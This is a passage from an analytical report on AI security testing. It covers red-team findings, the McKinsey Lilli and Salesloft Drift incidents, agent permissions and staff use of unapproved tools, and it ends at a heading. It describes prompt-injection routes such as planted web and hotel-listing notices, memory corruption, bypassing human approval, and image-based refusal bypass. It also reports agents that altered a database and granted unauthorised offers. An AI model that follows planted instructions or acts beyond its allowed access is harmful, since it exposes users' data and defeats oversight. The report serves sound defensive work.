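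In the tailored attack, testers should use only what a real attacker could know, just as they get only a real attacker's access. An open-source project publishes its agents' configuration, so its testers can reasonably use the names of the agents' tools. Testers of a bank's internal assistant would need to explain how an outsider could have learned the same details.

The format of the text and the user's request also affect whether a model follows an injection. In the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed 3.9% of injections when software had reduced the page to plain text, but 1.1% when they received the page's HTML, which can reveal that a passage is hidden. Andrews found that Claude models did not act on planted test headers by default, but obeyed them in seven of nine runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions. A realistic scenario should therefore use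 requests that employees make, including careless ones.

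## What tests of real AI products found and what was fixed

Most planted instructions on the public web are crude, so the danger to a company depends largely on how well its own AI products would withstand more sophisticated attacks. Microsoft, which tests its own products, and several companies that sell security services have published results from tests of AI products. They describe the flaws in useful detail but seldom count them, and only Cobalt, a penetration-testing company, gives figures on fixes.

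### How Microsoft chooses what to test

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team. By October 2024, the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations, from bare models to assistants built into other software. The team looked mainly for conventional security flaws in 2021 but later spent more of its time on harmful content, such as biased images, so only part of the paper concerns the weaknesses discussed here.

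The team describes each attack by its system, its actor, the methods used, the weakness that let them work, and the impact. In an indirect prompt injection attack on an email assistant, for example, the actor might be a scammer. The team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, so the actor isn't always hostile.

Like OWASP, the team starts planning from a harm that would matter and works back to the routes an attacker could take. One customer might use a model to write stories while another uses the same model to summarise patients' records, where a failure would be much more serious.

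Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well as attacks computed from a model's internal parameters, which outsiders usually can't see. The most effective attacks tended to exploit several weaknesses across the application. In one operation, the testers started with prompt injection and ended up extracting private user data.

The review is a good guide to how a large, well-funded team worked up to late 2024. It doesn't give the number of flaws, their severity or the share that Microsoft fixed, so it can't show how vulnerable the 100 products were.

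### Ordinary flaws in AI products

In one of the review's five case studies, an AI service that processes video used an outdated component with a known type of flaw. The flaw, which was unrelated to the model, could have let an attacker reach internal resources and gain higher privileges. The developers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment, so that a future flaw in it would do less damage. This is the only case study of the five that reports a repair.

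Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use an internal AI platform called Lilli to search the firm's research and analyse documents. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the security start-up's automated agent found a SQL injection flaw in a part of Lilli that required no login. According to CodeWall, within two hours the agent could read and change the entire production database. CodeWall says the accessible data included 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts.

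In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised third party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

The two accounts can both be largely true. CodeWall mostly describes what its agent could have reached, while McKinsey describes what investigators found had been accessed. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a personal commentary on the case, draws this distinction and notes that CodeWall published no evidence showing whether its totals were records the agent had retrieved or only counts of what the database held. But CodeWall also reports that the agent retrieved live data and read individual employees' search histories.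 McKinsey's statement covers client information and doesn't mention employee data.

CodeWall claimed that its agent could access the messages and accounts, but did not claim to have copied them all or to have taken anyone's credentials. Some retellings overstate this. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026), a white paper from a consulting firm, states that the agent extracted all 46.5 million messages and the credentials of 57,000 users.

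It is also unclear whether McKinsey had authorised the test. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he considered McKinsey's public policy on reporting vulnerabilities to be explicit authorisation. The commentary objects that such a policy does not give blanket permission to explore a production database, and that nobody has confirmed that Lilli was in scope. CodeWall's agent had suggested McKinsey as a target. A company that wants a test like this would do better to commission one and agree the limits first.

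CodeWall got in without prompt injection, so testing only Lilli's responses to hostile text would have missed the flaw. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had also missed it for more than two years. McKinsey did not address this claim in its statement.

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an attacker who got in could have changed how it answered thousands of consultants without touching its code. CodeWall argues that the logs would show no trace of such a change. The commentary calls that too absolute, since a company may record database changes or keep earlier versions of its prompts. A conventional tester might only report the flaw as a data leak, while an AI scenario would also test whether anyone notices an altered prompt. Testers could do this by making a harmless change to a copy of the system.

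### Flaws in models and agents

Other flaws come from the model itself. In another of Microsoft's case studies, testers examined a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused text requests for illegal content, but often complied when the request came through an image.

Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) reports the "frequency" and "severity" of each type of flaw that the company's testers found in AI applications. Frequency appears to be a type's share of all AI findings, and severity appears to be the share of that type's findings that testers rated high risk.

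| Type of flaw | Share of AI findings | Share rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, direct or indirect | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6.2% | 28% |
| Excessive freedom to act through tools | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plug-ins and theft of the model | 0.5% | 50% |

On this reading, prompt injection accounts for about 40% of all the high-risk AI findings. Cobalt's article doesn't give the total number of findings, but the smallest total that fits all the percentages is about 400. A multiple such as 800 would also fit. The 50% in the last row could therefore represent just two flaws, one of them high-risk, which would be too few to support Cobalt's description of these flaws as "catastrophic".

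Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) is the most useful recent account of agent testing. After a year of tests on agents already in use, the red team added seven types of failure to a list it first published in April 2025. The new types include plug-ins whose descriptions contain hostile instructions, attacks through what an agent sees on a screen, and misleading material that enters a long session early and affects later steps.

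Instructions placed in outside content remained the most reliable way to attack an agent. A single successful injection could corrupt an agent's memory and so affect later sessions. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on the agent revealing details of its own tools or design. Testers bypassed human approval of an agent's actions more consistently than any other safeguard.

Microsoft describes these frequencies only in words such as "high", and doesn't report how many agents it tested or how many flaws its product teams fixed. It also says the year's work disproved some predictions in the original list, but doesn't name them. The account is therefore more useful for finding scenarios to test than for estimating probabilities. It supports testing tasks from start to finish, because a sequence of steps can do harm even when no single step looks suspicious.

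Milliman tested a much simpler target, a fictional travel assistant for Cornwall, England, that it had built for the purpose. The assistant's protections were written instructions to the model and a guardrail meant to limit requests to travel. DeepKeep, an Israeli AI security company, attacked it through its public interface without seeing the code. An automated attacker ran tests at scale, and researchers handled the harder conversations by hand. They tried to pull the assistant off topic, make it break its rules and get it to leak internal information.

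DeepKeep reported nine findings. The assistant inserted fake records into a database, changed the database's structure and disclosed a supposed customer's booking details without checking who was asking. It also confirmed a free night that nobody had authorised. Some findings were much less serious, such as an invented story about conflict between tourists and locals.

Milliman writes in its summary that attackers could bypass the guardrail across "virtually the entire" OWASP list of ten risks to agents, but its table of findings covers only six of them. Four of the nine findings are cases of tool misuse.

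Milliman also gives an example in which a hotel owner planted a false notice in the hotel's own listing. When a customer later asked an ordinary question about rooms, the assistant replied that rival hotels had lost their licences. A filter on customers' messages could not have caught this, because the customer's message was harmless.

Milliman nevertheless tried to fix the problems by filtering users' messages with DeepKeep's own firewall. It blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests. Milliman doesn't say how many attacks or requests there were, or whether any of the nine findings were resolved. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the firewall would block about 40 legitimate requests for every attack it stopped. Milliman also recommends controls on tool calls and output, but the exercise didn't test them.

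The assistant in this exercise was built to demonstrate weaknesses, so the results are poor evidence of how often commercial products have them. The exercise is more useful for showing how an assistant can fail when its rules exist only as written instructions, since nothing else was in place to prevent the changes to the database.

### How serious the findings are

The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* covers more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of the findings in AI applications as high risk, compared with 12% of findings across all tests. The 2025 edition gave almost the same figures, 32% and 13%.

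These percentages are shares of findings, not of applications. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025), a press release, instead states that 32% of *tests* found serious flaws, which is a different claim because one test can produce several findings. Both editions of the report support Cyentia's version, which counts findings.

The high-risk share can also be high because testers found few minor problems. If they find three high-risk flaws and 22 minor ones in a conventional application, the share is 12%. If they find the same three and only six minor ones in an AI application, it is 33%, although the applications are equally dangerous. Testers have had decades to learn which minor faults to look for in ordinary websites, which may explain some of the gap.

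Cobalt's customers pay for tests and choose which applications to submit, perhaps starting with those that worry them most, so they are not a random sample of companies either. The severity ratings come from a vendor that benefits if customers think AI is risky. Cyentia analysed the data independently, but that can't correct for who bought a test or how the testers rated a flaw. The 16,500 tests cover every kind of target, and it is unclear how many involved AI, so the headline total makes the AI results look more precise than they are.

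### More repairs, but slower ones

According to Cyentia, Cobalt's customers fixed 38% of the high-risk flaws in AI applications, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test. Cobalt puts the rate for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, at 77.3%. Cobalt also writes that customers leave two high-risk AI flaws open for each one they fix, but its own fix rate of 38.4% works out to about 1.6.

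Cyentia also reports that the typical organisation, meaning one in the middle of the range, fixes 86% of its high-risk findings. The API rate is probably a fairer comparison for the 38%, which is a share of findings. A few large companies with many open flaws could lower that share without changing the figure for the typical organisation.

The time customers took to fix a high-risk AI flaw rose from 19 to 36 days, even as they fixed more of these flaws. Both times exclude unfixed flaws. If companies fix the easy flaws first and the hard ones later, the recorded time will rise even if no individual repair has become slower.

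Suppose testers find 100 high-risk flaws each year. In the first year, companies fix the 21 easiest, with a median of 19 days. In the second, they fix 21 similar flaws just as quickly, plus 17 harder ones that all take longer. The median for all 38 now falls between the 19th and 20th fastest repairs, which are among the slowest of the easy group. SC Media reported in 2025 that AI flaws usually took between a week and a month to fix, so the median in this example would rise to about a month.

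Cobalt gives this explanation for the rise, and had written before the increase, in its *State of LLM Application Security Report*, that the 19-day figure reflected the easiest repairs. That makes the explanation more credible than one invented afterwards, but Cobalt has not shown how long easy and hard repairs took in each year, and a general slowdown could produce the same rise. Cobalt's earlier report calls the 19 days a mean, while its 2026 article calls it a median. A few very slow repairs can raise a mean considerably, so if the 19 days was a mean, the median was probably lower and the increase larger than it appears.

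The median organisation takes 39 days to fix high-risk flaws of all kinds, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026). When companies fix an AI flaw, they therefore seem to take about as long as with any other flaw. AI applications differ mainly in how many flaws companies leave unfixed.

A measure that includes unfixed flaws would be more informative. Cobalt uses one for whole organisations, called the half-life, which is roughly the time a company takes to fix half of its high-risk findings. The half-life is ten days for the best performers and 249 days for the slowest tenth. Customers as a group have fixed only 38% of high-risk AI flaws, so on a simple count they have not yet fixed half.

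Some of the flaws may still be open because they are recent. Companies started using LLM applications only a few years ago, so testers probably reported many of these flaws shortly before the data ended. The repair rate could rise as companies fix them, even if companies don't change how they treat new findings.

### Why findings stay open

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann attributes the low repair rate largely to flaws inside LLMs, which a customer's security staff often can't fix directly. This is plausible for prompt injection, the most common finding. A customer can still limit the damage by restricting the data a model can access, as Ollmann recommends.

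Repair rates for prompt injection are harder to interpret than those for an outdated component, which a developer has either replaced or not, because companies may disagree about what counts as a repair. If a company removes an assistant's permission to send mail, the model is as easy to hijack as before, but the worst outcome may no longer be possible. One company might mark this finding as resolved while another leaves it open. A third might block only the tester's exact attack and call the flaw fixed.

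Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, because a repair can introduce new risks. Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 models. Like Sinha and colleagues, the red team expects engineers to contain prompt injection but not eliminate it, much as they did with buffer overflows, an old type of memory error. The team aims to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. A company with this aim might reasonably leave some findings unfixed if it judges the remaining risk to be small.

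Microsoft also separates finding flaws from fixing them. Its red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the staff and budget to fix them. This leaves the testers free to criticise, but they depend on others to act on their findings.

In some companies, those people resist. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked on AI red teaming or closely related tasks. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Fixing a flaw found that late can be expensive and delay the launch, particularly if the flaw is in the basic design.

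One interviewee's team found it could pause the sensors connected to an AI weather-prediction system. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and the furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. On the fifth day of another test, a second interviewee's boss hinted that the attackers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The second interviewee also described a government project in which six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

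Ren and colleagues also found companies that fixed only the worst problems. An engineer at an online retailer said the company did not want to be the least compliant in its industry but was content to be the second least, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. In another case, a manager told testers to avoid attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them. Testers who follow that instruction can't find out whether the fixes worked.

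Most interviewees dealt with harmful content rather than security, and more than half had less than a year of experience. They were mainly testers, and managers or developers might have described the same events differently. The study can't show how often companies ignore findings, or whether the same happens elsewhere. But it gives a second explanation for low repair rates, which is that companies leave some fixable flaws open because repairs would be costly and disruptive.

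Cobalt's data are consistent with this. Cyentia found that fast and slow organisations start with about the same share of high-risk findings and begin to differ after the test report arrives. In the accompanying survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. Executives who think repairs are on schedule have little reason to assign more staff to them.

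### Whether testing reduces harm

The most useful study would compare organisations that ran AI exercises with similar ones that did not, and count later incidents in both groups. None of the sources discussed here does this. Microsoft, Cobalt and Milliman all describe systems that someone tested, and Ren and colleagues interviewed people involved in testing.

Cyentia comes closest to showing whether testing reduces successful attacks. It found that organisations with continuous testing programmes were 4.5 times as likely to fix critical findings within three days as those that tested occasionally or mainly to satisfy a rule. But both groups ran tests, and Cyentia measured how quickly they fixed flaws, not how many attacks succeeded. Companies with continuous programmes may also have larger budgets and better engineers, who would fix flaws quickly under any testing programme.

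Even a direct comparison would be difficult because serious incidents are rare, and companies that test a lot probably also monitor their systems more closely, so they may notice and record more incidents. A large company could avoid some of these problems by testing a randomly chosen half of its applications, allowing time for repairs, and then having a new team attack all of them. If the new team succeeded less often against the half already tested, the testing probably made those applications safer against that kind of attack.

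Until someone does this, repair rates are a reasonable substitute, because a test can hardly reduce risk if nobody acts on the findings. But a company can inflate its rate by fixing only the simplest flaws or by persuading testers to lower the severity of the difficult ones. The rate is more reliable if testers set the severity before repairs begin, the company counts open findings as well as closed ones, and someone repeats the original attack and several variations before the flaw is marked as fixed.

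## Evidence on AI identities with excess permissions

A company that can't repair its supplier's model can still limit what the model's account may do. In two recent surveys, most security staff said that AI systems get more access than they should, and one survey found far more incidents at companies where they do. But surveys are weak evidence that excess access causes incidents, and in the best-documented theft of an AI product's access, the attackers didn't need to fool a model.

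### How AI accounts come to hold too much access

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 27% of whom said that setting up and maintaining a typical agent's login took at least four days of engineering time. Baron suggests that teams may reuse an existing account or key to avoid this work. In a question that allowed more than one answer, only 36% said that their agents had dedicated identities, while 43% reported using shared service accounts, which serve several programs at once.

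Shared accounts accumulate permissions. Suppose ten programs use one account and each needs a different database. The account needs access to all ten databases, so every program, including a newly added AI assistant, can open nine it doesn't need. Each permission was reasonable when someone granted it, and removing one later could break a forgotten program.

Other agents use a person's access. In Baron's survey, 31% said that agents operated under a human user's identity. An assistant that acts as a finance manager can open everything the manager can, even when it needs only one email to complete a request. Much of this access may have done little harm while only the manager had it, because people rarely go through old folders, but an assistant can search all of them in seconds. Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), a summary of the same survey, likewise describes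 inherited permissions as an old problem that the speed and autonomy of agents make worse.

A long-lived key is excessive in how long it lasts rather than in what it allows. Anyone who copies it can keep using it until someone cancels it, even if the project it was made for ended long ago. Among Baron's respondents, 9% said their organisation rarely or never replaced its agents' keys, 21% said it did so monthly or less often, and 33% didn't know.

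Connectors between online services combine several of these problems. An employee or administrator approves the link once, and the outside supplier then holds a token that may work for months or years. Nothing in the connector's normal operation prompts a review. In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran for the identity company Oasis Security, 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. It is also often unclear who would review the connector. Baron found that the security department decided how agents get access in 28% of organisations, developers in 21% and the IT department in 19%, while 9% had no clear owner.

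None of these causes is peculiar to AI, which fits the impression of SpecterOps's testers that companies in a hurry are repeating old mistakes.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, supplied by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies had connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce, and Drift held tokens for these connections. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

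The cause was a break-in at the supplier. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that Salesloft found the attackers had been in its GitHub account as early as March. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. At the time, Salesloft did not explain how they got into either or why it kept the tokens there.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems, and Google considered finding these their main aim. They also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google therefore extended its warning beyond Salesforce connections and told all Drift customers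 to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised.

One victim, Cloudflare (2025), used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August, and on 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had sometimes pasted secrets into these cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, but no sign that anyone had misused them.

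Cloudflare does not state which records Drift needed. A chatbot that takes enquiries from visitors probably doesn't need to read every existing support case, so excess permissions may well have made the loss larger. Least privilege would have reduced what each token could open, but it would not have prevented the theft, because the attackers took the tokens from the supplier.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. In an alert that day, Salesloft asked customers to renew their connections without saying that anyone had stolen the old tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned that it was a victim on 23 August, six days after the theft. It then disconnected all outside services from Salesforce, issued new keys and started replacing them weekly. Cloudflare advises other companies to give outside applications only the access they need, to keep vendors off administrator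 accounts and to monitor for unusually large exports.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the company's incident report, as covered in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test containing malware.

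On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to attack the service that approves withdrawals. In Constantin's detailed account, the AI tool helped the attackers reach more computers, but stolen credentials made the theft possible. This is a smaller role for the tool than Constantin describes in the opening, where the attackers use it to take control of the exchange's wallets.

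In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance reported no evidence that a wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers seem instead to have got a legitimate service to use its own authority on their behalf, much like Hardy's confused deputy. This part of the attack needed no language model.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element of the hack was the victim's AI tool. He describes the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reuse of credentials and an "over-broad deployment permission", as classic ones that did not require an AI model. He adds that this is the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

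Segal's argument usefully corrects accounts that present the theft as an AI attack. However, the AI tool wasn't necessarily important just because it was new. The attackers might have reached the two developers' systems without it, perhaps more slowly. It isn't clear from the public accounts what the tool could access or whether the attackers tricked its model. They may have used it as the engineer would have, with the access it already had. The excessive permission that Segal mentions may not have belonged to the tool. Cybore sells software for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in fake interviews, though less of one in AI permissions.

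Binance immediately suspended deposits and withdrawals. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the company also rebuilt systems and retired credentials related to the affected engineers. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

### Stolen keys and tricked models

In the Drift theft, the attackers took valid keys and used them directly, so making the chatbot better at resisting prompt injection would not have prevented it. When an attacker tricks a model instead, the application keeps its key and uses it to carry out the attacker's request. In OpenAI's test on its office vending machine, for example, the agent changed prices with access it was supposed to have.

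The difference matters when a company chooses its defences.

| Measure | Against a stolen key | Against a tricked model |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing keys often | Limits how long the key works | Little effect, because the application always has the current key |
| Accepting the key only from known network addresses | Can stop an outsider from using it | Little effect, because requests come from the usual address |
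| Making the model harder to hijack | No effect | Fewer attacks succeed |
| Removing access the task doesn't need | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Watching for unusual exports or actions | Can reveal the theft | Can reveal the attack, although the activity may look more normal |

In Baron's survey, 81% of respondents agreed that manipulating an agent's prompts could make it reveal passwords or tokens, which an attacker could then use without the agent. A well-designed application prevents this by keeping these credentials in ordinary software, where the model never reads them.

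The Drift theft is therefore good evidence that AI products can expose a company through the keys they hold, but it isn't evidence of how often attackers hijack models. The Binance incident is partly a case of stolen keys, and its AI tool can't be classified without more information. A company that planned its exercises around these two incidents would test what happens after a supplier or an engineer loses a key, but it would still need a separate scenario for prompt injection.

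### What Teleport's survey found

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) found a 76% incident rate at organisations with over-permissioned AI, compared with 17% at those that gave AI only the access its task required. This is the most quoted statistic on the subject. Teleport, which sells software that controls access to computer systems, commissioned a market research firm to interview 205 security and infrastructure leaders by telephone in December 2025, all at organisations with at least 500 employees.

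Teleport doesn't say whether the 76% and 17% rates cover confirmed incidents, suspected incidents or both. Of all the organisations surveyed, 35% had a confirmed AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one, or 59% in total. Teleport reports that 70% of organisations gave AI more access than they would give a person doing the same job. If these are the organisations it calls over-permissioned, the weighted average of the two rates is 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 17%, or about 58%, which is close to the 59% total.

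Another comparison in the survey gives the same result. The incident rate was 72% among the 67% of respondents who were confident in their AI systems and 33% among the others, for an average of 59% across all respondents. If Teleport had counted only confirmed incidents, both averages should be close to 35%. The 76% and 17% rates therefore almost certainly include incidents that respondents suspected but couldn't prove.

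On the same assumption about group sizes, roughly 109 of 144 organisations with over-permissioned AI reported an incident, compared with about ten of the other 61. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though ten is a small number. The 95% confidence interval for the incident rate in the smaller group is about 9% to 28%, far below the 76% rate in the larger group.

Suspected incidents can't explain the whole gap either. About 49 organisations only suspected an incident. Even if all 49 were in the over-permissioned group, about 60 of its 144 members (42%) would still have had a confirmed incident, around two and a half times the rate in the other group. So the association is probably real, although it could be much weaker for confirmed incidents than in the published figures.

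The survey's incident rates appear to be shares of organisations that had or suspected at least one incident. An organisation with one incident counts the same as an organisation with 20, so the survey can't show how many more incidents organisations with excessive permissions had. Teleport (2026) therefore overstates the result when it states in its press release that these companies experience "4.5x more security incidents", and InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* repeats the claim in similar words.

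### Why the survey doesn't establish cause

Teleport says in its press release headline that over-permissioned AI systems "drive" higher incident rates. Its survey measured access and incidents at the same time, so it can't show that one caused the other.

Companies that use AI more heavily may both grant it more access and have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Teleport attributes the 84% incident rate in financial services to those firms being further ahead in adopting AI, but it doesn't apply the same reasoning to permissions. It also found that confident organisations had more than twice the incident rate of the others. Confidence itself is unlikely to cause incidents, and these organisations have probably deployed more AI.

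Incidents could also lead companies to discover excess permissions, the reverse of the order Teleport assumes. After an incident, investigators look closely at what the AI system could access and often find more than anyone expected. A company that has never had an incident may have just as much excess access without knowing it, and would then tell the interviewer that its permissions were appropriate.

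Teleport calls access the "single most predictive factor" it found, but it publishes only simple comparisons of percentages. To separate the effect of access from that of heavier AI use, it would have to compare companies that use similar amounts of AI for similar jobs. Teleport also doesn't define an AI-related incident. Respondents worried most that AI would confidently apply a wrong configuration, so some incidents may have been mistakes with no attacker involved.

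Least privilege still makes sense, because an account that can't open a file can't leak it. Narrower access should prevent some incidents and make others less damaging. Teleport's survey measured whether incidents happened, not how much damage they did.

### What respondents say about excess access

The Cloud Security Alliance survey that Baron describes is more useful for understanding the causes of excess permissions than their consequences. Aembit, another company that sells identity software, paid for it and helped write the questions. The survey collected 228 responses online in January 2026. Baron reports that 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need, 21% "strongly" and 53% only "somewhat".

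Respondents gave their opinions about agents, and nobody checked any accounts. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Since 18% of respondents reported no use of AI agents, some may have been judging agents they had only heard about.

Answers about what organisations do are probably more reliable. When Baron asked how an agent's access is usually determined, only 18% chose the agent's own permissions, while 23% said it depends on the permissions of the person making the request and 11% named a shared account. About half (52%) said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. Respondents may still be wrong about their own organisations, but the arrangements they describe would produce excess access.

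The report's summary exaggerates one result. According to the summary, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. In the detailed results, 68% cannot do so "very clearly", a group that would include organisations that can do it fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it.

Teleport's 70% and Baron's 74% measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. Teleport asked whether AI has more access than a person in the same role, while Baron asked about access beyond what the task requires. An email assistant that only has to summarise new messages but has the same permissions as its user would have excessive access by Baron's measure but not by Teleport's. The definition of over-permissioned used here is closer to Baron's.

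A larger survey suggests that the underlying problem extends well beyond AI. Security Management reports on a study by the security company Sophos, which asked 5,000 IT and security leaders about breaches involving accounts and logins. The root causes included human error (42.7%), weak management of non-human accounts (40.6%) and poor visibility of the permissions given to outside applications (35.7%). These figures cover every kind of software account, including ones that run backups, so they can't be read as rates for AI. The survey asked about the causes of particular breaches, which is more informative than asking for general opinions, but respondents diagnosed those causes themselves.

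### What a cut in access is worth

Permissions can matter more than a moderate improvement in the model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an assistant's account can read 50,000 documents, its user needs only 2,000 of them, and 4% of attempts to hijack the assistant succeed. If a successful attack exposes everything the account can read, each attempt exposes an average of 2,000 documents (4% of 50,000).

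| Change | Success rate | Documents the account can read | Expected documents exposed per attempt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 50,000 | 2,000 | – |
| Halve the success rate | 2% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Remove unneeded access | 4% | 2,000 | 80 | 96% |
| Do both | 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 98% |

To get the same 96% reduction from the model alone, the company would have to lower the success rate from 4% to 0.16%.

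Removing unneeded access has a larger advantage over halving the attack success rate if the attacker keeps trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 98% if each attempt has a 4% chance of succeeding, and 87% if each has a 2% chance. Halving the success rate therefore lowers the expected number of documents exposed at least once by only about 12%, while removing the unneeded access still lowers it by 96%.

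The result depends heavily on the starting numbers. Cutting access reduces the expected loss by 1 − (documents needed ÷ documents readable), so if the account could read only 4,000 documents, cutting it to 2,000 would have the same effect as halving the attack success rate. Changing the model can also lower the success rate by much more than half. In the competition results published in 2026, attacks succeeded against the most resistant model at one-seventeenth the rate for the weakest, so switching from the weakest to the most resistant would reduce the expected loss by about 94%.

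The calculation also treats all documents as equally valuable. If the 2,000 documents the user needs account for half the total harm, removing access to the other 48,000 halves the expected harm, as halving the success rate would. An attacker may also be unable to copy everything. If each successful attack yields only 100 documents, cutting access from 50,000 to 2,000 narrows the attacker's choice of documents but does not reduce the number lost.

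Finally, the example assumes that access has no effect on the success rate and that the account can only read. An account that can also send payments or delete files creates risks that a count of documents doesn't capture. The example also ignores the time users may lose when an assistant with reduced access can't find something they unexpectedly need.

### What an exercise can measure

In an exercise, testers can use the assistant's own account to record which systems it can access and how many records it can read in each. That count can replace the invented figure of 50,000 documents. Unlike a survey, the test doesn't rely on respondents' beliefs about whether an agent's permissions are appropriate.

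An exercise can also measure whether anyone notices misuse. In a red-team exercise, testers could use the account in an unusual way on dummy records and time how long the defenders take to raise an alarm, identify the account and cut it off. Baron found that 64% of respondents were moderately or very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, while 7% said they had no clear way to do so. An exercise would show whether that confidence is justified at a particular company. Cloudflare's experience suggests that the standard should be demanding, because the attackers were able to return over five days and the company first heard of the problem from its suppliers.

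Testers should try both stealing a key and tricking the model, since a company may detect one and miss the other. A login from an unfamiliar address might set off an alert, while records leaving through the assistant's normal connection might not. The defenders should also have to work out from the logs whether a person or the agent acted, which may be impossible if both use the same account.

A customer's security tests can't normally cover its supplier's systems. Testing at Cloudflare would not have found the intruders in Salesloft's GitHub account, but a review of Drift's connection could have shown in advance which records its token could access.

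The hardest part is deciding how much access a task needs, because employees tend to ask for more access than they use and can't foresee every request. Logs of what the assistant has opened over several months are a reasonable starting point. The company can remove access the assistant has never used, keep a quick way to restore it, and rerun the permission test to confirm the removal.

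## Evidence on staff use of unapproved AI tools

A company can restrict an AI tool's access only if it knows staff are using the tool. Breach studies, monitoring data and surveys all suggest unsanctioned use is common, but their figures are hard to compare because some count companies and others count employees, conversations or alerts. There is much less evidence on how much harm this use does, and almost none on whether exercises reduce it.

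### What people count as unsanctioned use

| Type | Typical case | Where a company might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account on a public chatbot | An employee pastes in a contract to get a summary before a meeting | Web traffic and browser records |
| Unapproved browser extension | A writing aid that can read the pages an employee opens | List of installed extensions |
| AI feature inside approved software | A supplier adds a summarising tool to a product the company already uses | Supplier notices and administrator settings |
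| Agent installed by staff | A programmer connects a coding agent to company files | Installed software, keys and access approvals |

An employee who uses a personal AI account for work gives company data to a supplier that has no contract with the company. A browser extension can keep reading pages after the employee has forgotten about it. According to LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), 73% of AI extensions request high or critical permissions. An employee who uses an AI feature that a supplier has added to approved software may not have broken any rule. An AI agent can act with whatever access the employee gives it, which adds the problem of excess permissions.

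Some AI use is hard to classify because the login looks official but the company does not control what happens to the data. LayerX found that 14.4% of the AI conversations held under a company login used a personal licence in this way, or about 8% of all the conversations it observed. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same data, wrongly gives 14.4% as the share of all conversations.

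### What IBM's 43% and 92% refer to

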